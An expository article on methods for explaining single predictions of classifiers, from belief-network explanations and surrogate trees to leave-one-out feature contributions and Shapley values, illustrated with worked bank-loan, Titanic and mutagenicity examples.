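# Explaining individual decisions of black-box classifiers

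## What it means to explain one decision of a classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns cases to classes. Engineers fit it to examples with known classes and then apply it to new cases, such as loan applications, hospital patients or incoming emails. Explaining an individual decision means stating why the classifier produced its output for one such case. Machine learning researchers proposed many of the general methods for this between 2008 and 2016, though work on particular kinds of model goes back to the medical expert systems of the 1970s.

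Suppose a bank's classifier takes three numbers about an applicant: her yearly income, her debts and her years in her current job. Each of these input variables is a feature, and her three values make up an instance, x. The classifier f returns a class probability for each class, say 0.42 for "will repay" and 0.58 for "will default". The bank lends only if the probability of repayment is above 0.5, so it refuses her, and she asks why. In other applications the features are words or pixels, and some classifiers return only a label. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use a definition that covers both kinds of output. A classifier maps an instance to one number between 0 and 1 for each class, and a bare label is the case where one class gets 1 and the rest get 0.

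People call a classifier a black box when they can see only its inputs and outputs, or when its inner workings are accessible but too complex to understand, as in a large neural network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, are mainly concerned with this complexity, and complain that most machine learning methods give no information about how they arrived at a particular decision. Doctors wanted such explanations much earlier. Suermondt and Cooper (1993), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, cite a 1981 survey in which physicians' most prominent requirement for using a computer adviser was that it could explain its advice.

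### One case against the whole model

Data analysts have long ranked features by how much they help a classifier over a whole data set. This global explanation is of little use to an applicant who was refused a loan. Debt may be the most important feature across all the bank's customers, but if she has no debts, it is probably not the reason for her refusal. Averages can also hide a feature's effect. If long service in one job raises the probability of repayment for half the applicants and lowers it equally for the other half, its average effect is zero, although it may have changed many individual decisions.

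Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, use artificial two-dimensional data to show how a feature's importance across a dataset can differ from its importance for one decision. The points of one class form a right-angled triangle. A feature selection method applied to the whole set correctly finds that both features matter equally, but near some edges one feature matters much more than the other. For example, if the triangle's corners are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the point (0.05, 0.5) lies just inside the vertical edge. Lowering its horizontal feature by slightly more than 0.05 moves it out of the triangle, while the vertical feature would have to change by at least 0.45, so the classification there depends almost entirely on the horizontal feature. At (0.5, 0.05) the roles are reversed, and at (0.48, 0.48), near the slanted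 edge, a small increase in either feature is enough. A local explanation, which concerns the output for a single instance, therefore has to differ between these points even though the classifier is the same.

In the same paper, Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, and measured each feature's local influence by the gradient of the class probability. For most compounds that contain an epoxide, a small ring with an oxygen atom in it, the epoxide raised the predicted probability of mutation. But for almost all the steroids that contain one, the epoxide's gradient was just below zero. Toxicologists had known since 1983 that steroids are immune to the mutagenic effect of epoxides. A chemist who relied on the global ranking of features would have wrongly blamed the epoxide in a steroid.

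### The classifier and the world

A local explanation can describe a model correctly and still mislead readers about the subject matter. In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko distinguished model-level from domain-level explanations. *Explaining Predictive Model Decisions* (Robnik-Šikonja and Štrumbelj, 2014) defines a model-level explanation as one that makes a particular model's prediction process transparent, and a domain-level explanation as one that tries to find the true causal relationship between the variables. Explaining a single prediction belongs to the model level. Robnik-Šikonja and Štrumbelj add that the domain level is usually unreachable, except in artificial problems where the relations and probabilities are known in advance.

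Suppose clerks at one of the bank's branches entered zero whenever an applicant left "years in current job" blank, and that branch happened to have many defaults. A classifier trained on those records may rate applicants with a zero as more likely to default. The explanation "refused because of zero years in the job" would then correctly describe the classifier's decision, even though it would be wrong about who repays loans.

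In the mutation study, Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 chemical features by their average gradient and checked the ranks of ten substructures that chemists already knew were toxic. Nine ranked close to the top, but the tenth, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st. Very few compounds in the data contained it, and too few of those were in the training set for the classifier to learn its effect. The gradients described the classifier accurately, but anyone who read them as a finding about nitrosamines would have dismissed a known hazard.

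Baehrens and colleagues openly accept this consequence. Their notion of explanation depends on the label the classifier gives, whether or not that label is right. This is what an engineer looking for errors needs, because an explanation of a wrong decision can show where it went wrong. Scientists who hope to learn about chemistry or credit must also assume that the classifier has captured the relationship in question. Robnik-Šikonja and Štrumbelj report that, empirically, more accurate models allow better explanations of the domain, but this is only a tendency. The mutation classifier performed respectably overall (84% area under the curve, where guessing gives 50%) and still missed the nitrosamines.

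### Trees, belief networks and extracted rules

Some classifiers need no separate method of explanation. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, and the path a case takes from the root to a leaf explains the decision. For example, a tree might refuse an applicant whose income is below 30,000 and who has spent less than two years in the job. Baehrens and colleagues called trees the only method then able to explain single decisions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give a longer list that includes decision rules, Bayesian networks and the naive Bayes classifier, whose output splits into one contribution per feature. Robnik-Šikonja and Štrumbelj question whether anyone can comprehend a large tree, but this worry applies more to the whole tree than to one path, because a balanced tree with a thousand leaves needs only about ten tests to reach any of them.

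Belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, prompted the most sustained early work. Such a network is a graph whose nodes are variables, such as symptoms and diseases, and whose arrows carry conditional probabilities. Given a patient's findings, it turns the prior probability of each disease into a posterior one. Jaap Suermondt's program INSITE, which he described in his 1992 dissertation at Stanford, was built to explain that shift for the patient at hand. It measured the importance of a finding $E_i$ by the cost of omitting it from the evidence $E$:

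$$H^-(E_i)=\sum_j P(d_j\mid E)\,\log\frac{P(d_j\mid E)}{P(d_j\mid E\setminus E_i)}$$

where the $d_j$ are the possible values of the diagnosis. Say the probability of an emergency is 0.8 given all findings, 0.5 without the blood pressure reading and 0.75 without the heart rate. With natural logarithms, omitting the blood pressure costs about 0.193 and omitting the heart rate about 0.007. The cost is never negative, so it gives the size of an influence without its direction; INSITE separately listed the findings that supported the conclusion and those that conflicted with it. It also traced the chains of arrows through which a finding acted, at a computational cost that, according to Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, grew exponentially with the size of the network.

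Suermondt and Cooper tested INSITE on six anesthesia residents and seven medical students. Each participant judged ten surgical cases before and after consulting ALARM, a belief network of 37 nodes that interprets monitor data. In half the cases they saw only ALARM's probabilities, and in the other half they could also call up INSITE's explanations. This gave 65 judgements of each kind. New wrong diagnoses appeared in seven judgements without explanations and in one with them (p = 0.03). An independent anesthesiologist rated confidence as having risen in 31 judgements with explanations and 19 without. Participants did not find the advice more helpful when it came with explanations, but they rated ALARM's model as too simple more often (24 times against 14). Suermondt and Cooper count this difference as significant at the lax level of p = 0.10.

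These results need some caution because thirteen people produced all 130 judgements, but the statistical tests treat the judgements as independent. More importantly, the researchers picked only cases that ALARM had diagnosed correctly, so anything that persuaded people to agree with the program counted as better diagnosis. Suermondt and Cooper left open whether explanations would create false confidence when the program was wrong. A model-level explanation does not by itself prevent false confidence, although the harsher ratings of ALARM suggest that explanations can at least show how little a model covers.

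Almond, Madigan and Mosurski (1997), in *Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks*, took another measure, the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence e it is the logarithm of P(e | H) divided by P(e | not H), and they displayed it through the colour and thickness of the network's own nodes and links. A balance sheet listed the weight of each finding. Lacave and Díez point out that these weights depend on the order in which the user enters the findings. The reason lies in how the total splits:

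$$W(H:e_1,e_2)=W(H:e_1)+W(H:e_2\mid e_1)$$

Any method that credits features one after another has difficulty with correlated features. If two symptoms nearly always occur together, the one credited first gets most of the weight and the other gets almost none.

All this work assumed a model whose structure people could inspect. That structure made it possible to show how information travels inside a belief network. General-purpose methods cannot do this, according to *a framework to explain bayesian models*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, though they do well at choosing the evidence that matters. Neural networks had no such readable graph, so Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treated the network as a black box and fitted a decision tree to its behaviour. A model that imitates another in this way is called a surrogate, and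 this one is global because a single tree imitates the network on all inputs.

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, labels the training examples with the network's predictions. It then generates artificial examples and labels them the same way, so that it considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test. It decides where to grow the tree next by multiplying the share of examples that reach a node by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A node with 40% of the examples and 10% disagreement scores 0.04, so it is expanded after a node with 10% of the examples and 50% disagreement, which scores 0.05. They capped the trees at 15 internal nodes and compared them with the networks and with trees grown directly from the data by C4.5, a standard algorithm. Fidelity is the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network agree.

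| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The networks outperformed the ordinary trees on every data set, which is a reason to use a network instead of a tree. The extracted trees summarize a network well, but they are less reliable for explaining a single decision. On the promoter data, the tree disagrees with the network on about one test case in seven, and in those cases its path explains a decision the network did not make. Even when the tree and the network give the same label, they may do so on different grounds. The rule for growing the tree also favours regions with many examples, so an unusual applicant is likely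 to fall in a part of the tree that was grown in little detail.

### What would change the output, and what produced it

The early general methods for explaining single decisions fall into two families. Local approximation describes how f behaves near the instance, and so which small changes would raise or lower the output. Decomposition divides the output among the features. For a network that detects cars, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) matches local sensitivity to the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" and contrasts it with the more basic question "what makes this image a car?"

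Even for a very simple classifier, the answers differ. Suppose a bank computes the score f(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and lends to anyone who scores at least 6. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $10,000 scores 8 − 3 = 5 and is refused the loan by one point. Locally, debt affects the score more than income does, since paying off $10,000 would add 3 points and earning $10,000 more would add 2.

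Decomposing the 5 points requires a baseline, which is a reference input, or a distribution of inputs, that represents the absence of the features. With a baseline of zero income and zero debt, income contributes +8 and debt −3. This is the usual reading of a linear model, in which each feature contributes its weight times its value, as in *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*. If the baseline is instead an average applicant, who has an income of 50,000 and debts of 20,000 and scores 4, this applicant's lower income contributes −2 and her lower debt +3, which added to the 4 again gives 5. Both decompositions are correct, although income is the main feature in her favour in the first and the only one against her in the second.

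*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) states the defining condition of a decomposition: the scores of all features must add up to f(x). The paper also concedes that further criteria are necessary. Assigning all 5 points to income and none to debt would satisfy the sum as well. For curved functions there is an added complication, which the Taylor expansion around a reference point x̃ brings out, as *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018) describes:

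$$f(x)=f(\tilde x)+\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde x)\,(x_i-\tilde x_i)+\text{higher-order terms}$$

The sum in the middle gives each feature its share. The higher-order terms include the joint effects of several features, which cannot be attributed to any one feature.

This expansion also connects the families. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) treats local sensitivity as a decomposition whose reference point is a tiny step from the instance, in the direction in which f falls fastest. For the applicant with 5 points, a step of 0.01 times the gradient in that direction gives an income of 39,800 and debts of 10,300, which score 4.87. The decomposition attributes the 0.13 difference to the features, 0.04 to income and 0.09 to debt, and leaves the other 4.87 points unexplained in the reference term.

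Other baselines are probabilistic. In a belief network, the baseline is the prior probability, before any findings are entered. Štrumbelj and Kononenko start from the expected prediction when no feature value is known, and they treat every combination of values as equally likely, including combinations that few real applicants would have. The right baseline depends on which comparison someone wants, and the formula for f does not determine that. An applicant who wants to know why she did worse than other customers needs the average customer as her baseline, while a bank that compares her with the customers it accepted needs a different one.

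## Leaving out one feature at a time

Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that calculates how common each feature value is within each class and multiplies these frequencies, treating the features as independent within each class. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which each term is one feature's contribution to the decision. Most classifiers contain no such sum, so in 2008 two research groups turned to a substitute that works on any classifier. They removed one feature value, kept the others, and measured how much the output changed.

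### The sum inside naive Bayes

Let c be the class of interest, c̄ the alternative, and a₁ to aₙ the feature values of the instance x. Bayes' rule gives the probability of c as P(c) times the product of all P(aᵢ | c), divided by P(x). The same holds for c̄. Dividing one by the other cancels P(x), and taking logarithms leaves

$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(\bar c\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(c)}{P(\bar c)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(a_i\mid c)}{P(a_i\mid \bar c)}$$

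The left side is the log odds of the class. The first term on the right is the log odds before anything is known about the instance, and each further term is the weight of evidence of one feature value, which Almond and colleagues also displayed in belief networks. In a belief network, the weight of a second symptom can depend on the first, but naive Bayes assumes that features are independent given the class, so their order makes no difference.

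Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the sum with a passenger on the Titanic, an adult woman travelling third class. About 32% of the people on board survived, and their model gives her a 67% chance. Her sex is the only value in her favour; her class counts against her, and so, slightly, does being an adult. Možina, Demšar and colleagues (2004), in *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier*, print the counts from which anyone can work out the terms (with natural logarithms):

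| | Survived | Died | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on board | 711 | 1,490 | −0.740 |
| Female | 344 | 126 | +1.744 |
| Third class | 178 | 528 | −0.347 |
| Adult | 654 | 1,438 | −0.048 |

For example, women made up 48.4% of the survivors and 8.5% of the dead. The first share is 5.72 times the second, and the logarithm of 5.72 is 1.744. The four terms add up to 0.609, which corresponds to a probability of 65%. The published figure is 67%, and the small difference presumably comes from estimating the probabilities slightly differently.

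A nomogram is a printed chart with rulers that the reader uses instead of doing a calculation. Možina and colleagues draw one ruler per feature and place each value on it according to its weight of evidence. They rescale the weights so that the largest, for being female, is worth 100 points. The woman in third class gets 100 points for her sex and loses 20 for her class and 3 for her age, and a last ruler converts the total of 77 into a probability. An unknown feature is worth 0 points. If all we know is that a passenger was a child, the chart gives a little under 50 points and a 52% chance of survival. Learning that the child travelled first class raises this to about 80%. Doctors already used similar charts for logistic regression, for instance to estimate the outcome of cancer treatments. The data mining program Orange still offers nomograms for both kinds of classifier, described in its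 documentation under *Nomogram*.

The terms describe the classifier exactly, including its mistakes. When Možina and colleagues compared their chart with one for logistic regression, the two agreed closely except on members of the crew. Everyone in the crew was an adult and most were men, so the independence assumption fails badly there. Naive Bayes counts a male crew member's sex against him once directly and again, in part, through his job.

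ExplainD, a system that Duane Szafron and colleagues presented in 2006, gave this kind of explanation for any additive classifier, meaning one whose score is a sum with one term per feature. But a hospital that replaced its naive Bayes model with a more accurate neural network would lose the chart. Štrumbelj and Kononenko argue for general methods so that users do not have to learn a new form of explanation whenever engineers install a better model, and can compare how different models treat the same patient.

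### Removing a feature from any classifier

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*, start from the difference between a classifier's output f(x) and its output without feature i. Suermondt's INSITE had measured the effect of omitting a finding in much the same way, but it worked on belief networks, which can run with a finding missing. Most classifiers need a value for every feature. A bank's neural network, for example, has no setting for "income unknown", and entering zero would mean that the applicant earns nothing.

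Their solution is to try every value the feature can take and average the outputs, weighting each value by how common it is in the data:

$$f(x\setminus i)=\sum_{s}P(a_s)\,f(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},a_s,x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)$$

Suppose a bank's classifier gives an applicant who has been in her job a short time a 0.42 probability of repaying. If she had been there a long time and everything else were unchanged, the probability would be 0.62. Of the bank's customers, 30% have been in their jobs a short time and 70% a long time, so the weighted average is 0.3 × 0.42 + 0.7 × 0.62 = 0.56. The leave-one-out difference is 0.42 − 0.56 = −0.14, which means that her short time in the job lowers her predicted probability by 14 percentage points compared with a prediction made without knowing how long she has been there.

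Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko express the difference on three scales. One is the plain difference of probabilities. Another is information, the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. The third is weight of evidence, the difference between their log odds. Because all three rise and fall with the probability, they always agree on whether a feature value speaks for or against a class. They can disagree on whether a point in favour outweighs a point against. Take a different applicant whose probability of repaying is 0.90. Without knowledge of her debts it would be 0.80, and without knowledge of her time in the job 0.97:

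| Scale | Debts | Time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.10 | −0.07 |
| Information (bits) | +0.17 | −0.11 |
| Weight of evidence (bits) | +1.17 | −1.85 |

Her debts matter more on the first two scales, but her time in the job matters more on the third, because a given change in probability counts for more in log odds when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Lowering the probability of repayment from 0.97 to 0.90 more than triples the chance of default, from 3% to 10%. A lender who cares about the number of defaults has some reason to prefer log odds, although most applicants will find percentage points easier to follow.

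For naive Bayes the new method ought to return the old explanation, and Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko prove that averaging over a feature's values amounts to dropping the feature. The proof is short if one uses the form in which Kononenko had explained naive Bayes in the early 1990s, where each value contributes log₂ P(c | aᵢ) − log₂ P(c):

$$P(c\mid x)=P(c)\prod_{j}\frac{P(c\mid a_j)}{P(c)}$$

Averaging over the values of feature i leaves the other factors alone and turns the factor for i into

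$$\sum_s P(a_s)\,\frac{P(c\mid a_s)}{P(c)}=\frac{P(c)}{P(c)}=1$$

so the factor disappears. This form of the classifier assumes that the features are independent across the whole population as well as within each class. In ordinary software, which rescales the class probabilities so that they add up to 1, the equality is only approximate. For the woman in third class, dropping her sex from the sum gives a survival probability of 24.3%, while averaging over both sexes gives 25.9%.

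### A worked example and a test

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko demonstrate the method on a class C with a known rule. The four features, A₁ to A₄, are each 0 or 1. C is 1 exactly when A₁ is 1 and A₂ equals A₃, so A₄ has no effect. Assume that all 16 combinations are equally common and that the classifier has learned the rule perfectly.

The instance (1, 0, 0, 1) belongs to class 1. If A₁ is unknown, it is 1 half of the time, so the probability of class 1 falls from 1 to 0.5. If either A₂ or A₃ is unknown, the two are equal half of the time, so the probability again falls to 0.5. Removing A₄ changes nothing. A probability of 1 has infinite log odds, so the probabilities must first be smoothed. Adding one imaginary case per class to the 16 instances turns a probability of 1 into 17/18, or odds of 17 to 1, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The base-2 logarithm of 17 is 4.09, which gives the published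 result of 4.09 bits each for A₁, A₂ and A₃, and 0 for A₄.

Now take (0, 0, 1, 0), which belongs to class 0. Here A₁ is 0 and A₂ also differs from A₃. If A₁ is unknown, the class is still 0, because A₂ and A₃ differ. If A₂ or A₃ is unknown, the class is still 0, because A₁ is 0. Every feature gets 0, and the explanation is blank although the classifier is certain. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko report this failure themselves. The same calculation for two more instances shows when it happens (the numbers are bits in favour of the class that the instance belongs to):

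| Instance | Class | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 4.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two instances in the middle rows belong to class 0 for only one reason, which the method finds. When both reasons are present, the method finds neither, because leaving out one feature doesn't change the class while the other reason still holds. This affects 4 of the 16 instances, or a third of those in class 0.

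To test the method more widely, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko trained five kinds of classifier on five artificial problems. Because they had built the problems, they knew the true explanation for every instance and could measure how far the computed explanation was from it. The distance was smaller for classifiers that fitted the problem better. On the xor problem, where the class depends on whether an odd number of the relevant features are 1, the explanations for a decision tree were closer to the true ones than the explanations for naive Bayes.

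We can't conclude much about the quality of the explanation method from that contrast, though, because the test compares explanations with the problem rather than with the classifier. In an xor problem, each single value is equally common in both classes, so every term in the naive Bayes sum is log 1, which is zero. Naive Bayes therefore learns nothing, and an explanation that gives no feature any weight is correct for it. The test result supports the claim that explanations of a good model are a guide to the subject matter, but the test could miss a method's errors in explaining a badly fitted model.

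### Reasons that hide each other

Štrumbelj and Kononenko call this approach myopic and illustrate the problem with the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. The result is still 1 when either value is hidden, so each value appears irrelevant when left out alone. Similarly, if a bank would refuse an applicant for either her low income or her high debts, and she has both, leaving out one of them doesn't change the decision. The explanation therefore lists neither as a reason, even though each is enough for a refusal.

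The same thing happens with continuous features. *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions* (Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues, 2013) uses a rule that assigns class 1 if A₁ is above 0.5, or A₂ is above 0.7, or A₃ is above 0.5, where each feature lies between 0 and 1. Consider an instance with the values 0.47, 0.82 and 0.53. A₂ and A₃ each suffice for class 1, so every leave-one-out difference is zero. If A₃ is lowered to 0.40, only A₂ puts the instance in class 1. When all values between 0 and 1 are equally common, a random replacement for A₂ exceeds 0.7 with probability 0.3, so the difference for A₂ rises from 0 to 0.7, even though neither its value nor the rule has changed.

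Kononenko and colleagues conclude that removing single features is efficient and works when the features do not interact, but misleads when they do. This condition is stricter than necessary for finding which features matter. In an xor of two features, changing either one flips the class, and the method correctly marks both. But knowing both features raises the probability of the right class by only 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, while the method gives each feature 0.5, for a total of 1. For the instance (1, 0, 0, 1) above, the probability of its class rises from 0.25 to 1, but the three differences add up to 1.5. The method gives too much total credit to features that are each needed, and none to features that are each enough on their own. Leave-one-out differences therefore decompose the output only for additive models.

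An earlier paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2008), *Towards a Model Independent Method for Explaining Classification for Individual Instances*, set out criteria for such methods and tested this one along with several variations. It confirmed some of the method's strengths, found several shortcomings and proposed a replacement that takes interactions into account. The remedy, which led to the Shapley value, is to remove every possible subset of features, but this takes far more computation. For 20 features with ten possible values each, removing one at a time takes 180 altered inputs. There are more than a million subsets of 20 features, even before counting the possible replacement values.

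Removing one feature at a time is faster than accounting for subsets of features, which is a good reason to use the simpler method when a model has many features and few redundant ones. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes an R package that includes both the simpler method, called EXPLAIN, and the subset method, called IME.

### Customer scores, and importance without removal

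Lemaire, Feraud and Voisine (2008), in *Contact personalization using a score understanding method*, independently arrived at the same basic approach. As Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe it, a feature value's contribution is the classifier's output minus the average output when that feature varies. The purpose was commercial. A telephone company scores its customers by how likely they are to leave, but an employee can't tell from the score alone what to offer them. According to Luciano, Rebaï and Lemaire (2015), in *Increasing loyalty using predictive modeling in Business-to-Business Telecommunication*, the company Orange wanted an individual explanation to include the importance of each variable for this customer, the position of the customer's own value, and an action that could change the prediction. Orange's scoring software, Khiops, had an add-on for producing such explanations. For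 business customers, however, the company mostly settled for global reasons.

The distinction between a feature's importance and the position of its value is older. Kary Främling proposed contextual importance and utility in 1995, for decision support systems that weigh several criteria. The method varies one feature over its whole range while the others keep their values, but looks at the highest and lowest outputs instead of the average. Främling (2022), in *Contextual Importance and Utility*, defines the two quantities in a way that, for a single feature i and an output where higher is better, comes down to

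$$CI_i=\frac{\max_i f-\min_i f}{\max f-\min f},\qquad CU_i=\frac{f(x)-\min_i f}{\max_i f-\min_i f}$$

where maxᵢ and minᵢ are taken over the values of feature i alone, and max and min over all inputs. Importance is the share of the classifier's full range that this feature can cover for this instance. Utility places the present value between the worst (0) and the best (1).

In the bank example, the score is 2x₁ − 3x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. The applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $10,000 scores 5. If incomes run from 0 to $100,000 and debts from 0 to $50,000, changing only her income moves the score between −3 and 17, and changing only her debts moves it between −7 and 8. Changing both moves it between −15 and 20, a range of 35 points. Income therefore has an importance of 20/35, or 0.57, and a utility of 0.40, while debt has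 an importance of 0.43 and a utility of 0.80. Her current level of debt is good for her score, but changing her income could affect the score more.

Främling argues that a single number for influence cannot show both importance and utility. If the applicant earned $50,000, exactly the average, the leave-one-out difference for income would be zero, the same as for a feature the bank ignores. Contextual importance would still be 0.57, with a utility of 0.50, so she could see that a higher income could help.

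This is an advantage, but relying on extremes also has a drawback. If the range expands to include one customer who earns $1,000,000, the importance of income rises to 0.93 and that of debt falls to 0.07 for everybody, though the bank's formula is the same. An average weighted by how common each value is would hardly change. Redundant reasons are a problem for this method too. In Främling's own results for "1 OR 1", both inputs have an importance of zero, and their utility is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The joint importance of both inputs is 1, but someone has to think of grouping them before computing it.

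The method had little influence on later research. Främling writes in *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* that explanation researchers seem not to have noticed it, and that no new paper on it appeared between 1996 and 2019.

### Replacement values that make no sense

Every method so far changes one value and keeps the others, which can produce an instance that could not exist. The Titanic data contain 885 members of the crew and 109 children, but no child in the crew. To explain the prediction for a male sailor, the leave-one-out method estimates what the classifier would predict if his age were unknown. It does this by averaging the predictions for an adult and a child, with 5% of the weight on the child. With Možina and colleagues' counts, naive Bayes predicts a 14.5% chance of survival for the sailor and 29.0% for a boy in the crew. The weighted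 average is 15.2%, so by this method being an adult lowers the sailor's chance by 0.7 percentage points, and that effect comes entirely from a combination of values that never occurs in the data.

Here the effect is tiny, and naive Bayes's output for the boy is at least predictable. A flexible model such as a neural network may return almost anything for inputs unlike its training examples, because training never corrected its outputs there. High accuracy on real cases doesn't guarantee sensible outputs for these inputs either, since the real cases include none of them.

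Global rankings have the same problem. A common way to rank features over a whole data set is to shuffle one feature's values among the instances and measure how much worse the predictions get. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, warns that such rankings can be unreliable when features correlate strongly. In its car loan example, the features include the ratio of the loan to the car's value at the start and the same ratio at a later date. Shuffling either feature pairs one borrower's starting ratio with another borrower's later one.

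Whether impossible inputs invalidate an explanation depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to know how a formula responds to its inputs can legitimately try any input, because the formula is defined for all of them. An applicant wants to know what set her apart from other people, so people who cannot exist are irrelevant.

One fix is to weight each replacement value by how common it is among instances that share the other values. A child's age then gets no weight for a sailor, and the difference becomes zero. But this requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another, which is often harder to obtain than the classifier itself. It also changes what the difference measures, because a feature the classifier uses can now get a difference of zero. Suppose the bank's records list each income in both dollars and euros, and the classifier reads only the dollars. Only one dollar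 value is possible for a given euro value, so removing the dollars changes nothing and income in dollars gets a difference of zero. With the simple weights it would get its full effect, but the average would include people whose two incomes contradict each other.

Another option is to delete the feature from the data and train the classifier again. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had used retraining in their earlier work with Robnik-Šikonja. It avoids artificial inputs, but it produces a different classifier, which may compensate for the missing feature. If a bank's model is retrained without debts, it may infer them from other columns, and the comparison would then understate how much the original model relied on debts. This is a weakness for explaining the original model's decision, but less of one for finding out whether a feature carries information that the others lack.

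Statisticians still retrain models without a feature to measure how much predictive power it adds over a population. *Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero, 2025) includes this method, called LOCO ("leave one covariate out"), among the global measures it compares, along with several based on shuffling and on Shapley values. Its analysis assumes that no feature is a function of the others, which rules out cases such as an income recorded in two currencies.

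## Sharing the prediction among features by Shapley values

Leaving out one value at a time gives both values in "1 OR 1" a score of zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid this by also considering the expected result when both values are unknown. If all four combinations of two bits are equally common, the expected result is 3/4, because only "0 OR 0" gives 0. Learning either value raises it by 1/4, to 1. Since either value alone could produce the whole rise, their method gives each value half of it, or 1/8.

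### From differences to shares

Let N be the set of all features and S any subset of it. The prediction difference Δ(S) is the expected output when only the instance's values for the features in S are known, minus the expected output when no values are known:

$$\Delta(S)=\frac{1}{|A_{N\setminus S}|}\sum_{y\in A_{N\setminus S}}f(x_S,y)\;-\;\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{y\in A}f(y)$$

Here f is the classifier's output for the class of interest, x_S are the instance's values for the features in S, and y ranges over every combination of values of the features outside S in the first sum and of all features in the second. For "1 OR 1", Δ is 0 for the empty set and 1/4 for each of the other three subsets.

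These differences overlap, since each value alone accounts for 1/4 and the two together also account for 1/4. To separate what belongs to a single value from what belongs to a combination, Štrumbelj and Kononenko define the interaction of a subset as whatever its smaller subsets leave unexplained:

$$I(S)=\Delta(S)-\sum_{W\subsetneq S}I(W),\qquad I(\emptyset)=0$$

Each value on its own has an interaction of 1/4. For the pair, I is 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4. The minus sign means that the two values do less together than their separate effects would suggest, as one would expect of redundant reasons. Finally, the members of each subset share its interaction equally, on the grounds that it would not exist without every one of them:

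$$\varphi_i=\sum_{W\ni i}\frac{I(W)}{|W|}$$

Each value therefore gets 1/4 from its own effect and −1/8 from the pair, which makes 1/8.

This calculation also repairs the leave-one-out method's errors on the earlier rule with four features (class 1 exactly when A₁ is 1 and A₂ equals A₃). That method gave the first instance below a blank explanation and the second too much credit in total, whereas the new shares add up to the rise in the probability of each instance's class:

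| Instance | Rise to explain | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0), class 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1), class 1 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 5/24 | 5/24 | 0 |

In the top row, A₁'s Shapley value is four times A₂'s because A₁ can determine the class alone, whereas A₂ and A₃ can do so only together.

### Four axioms and one solution

Economists had met the same problem in another form. In a coalitional game, a set of players can earn something together, and a characteristic function v gives the worth of every group of players, with v(∅) = 0. The question is how to divide the earnings of the whole group fairly. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that only one division satisfies four conditions. The payments must add up to v(N) (efficiency). Two players who add the same amount to every group must get the same payment (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything must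 get nothing (dummy). If the players take part in two games, their payments for the combined game must equal the sum of their payments for each (additivity). The solution is the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction comes from averaging over orders of arrival. Suppose the players enter a room one at a time, and each gets what her arrival adds to the group already there. The formula gives her average amount over all n! orders. In "1 OR 1", whichever value comes first adds 1/4 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 1/8.

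Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that their equal division of interactions gives the Shapley value of the game with v = Δ. Their proof counts terms with the beta function, but a shorter proof considers the orders in which features can arrive. The interaction of a group W is credited to the member that arrives last, and each member is last in 1/|W| of all orders. Each member therefore receives I(W)/|W| on average.

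The efficiency axiom means that the features' shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the expected one, which makes the shares comparable across instances and classifiers. The dummy axiom means that a feature that never affects the output gets a share of zero.

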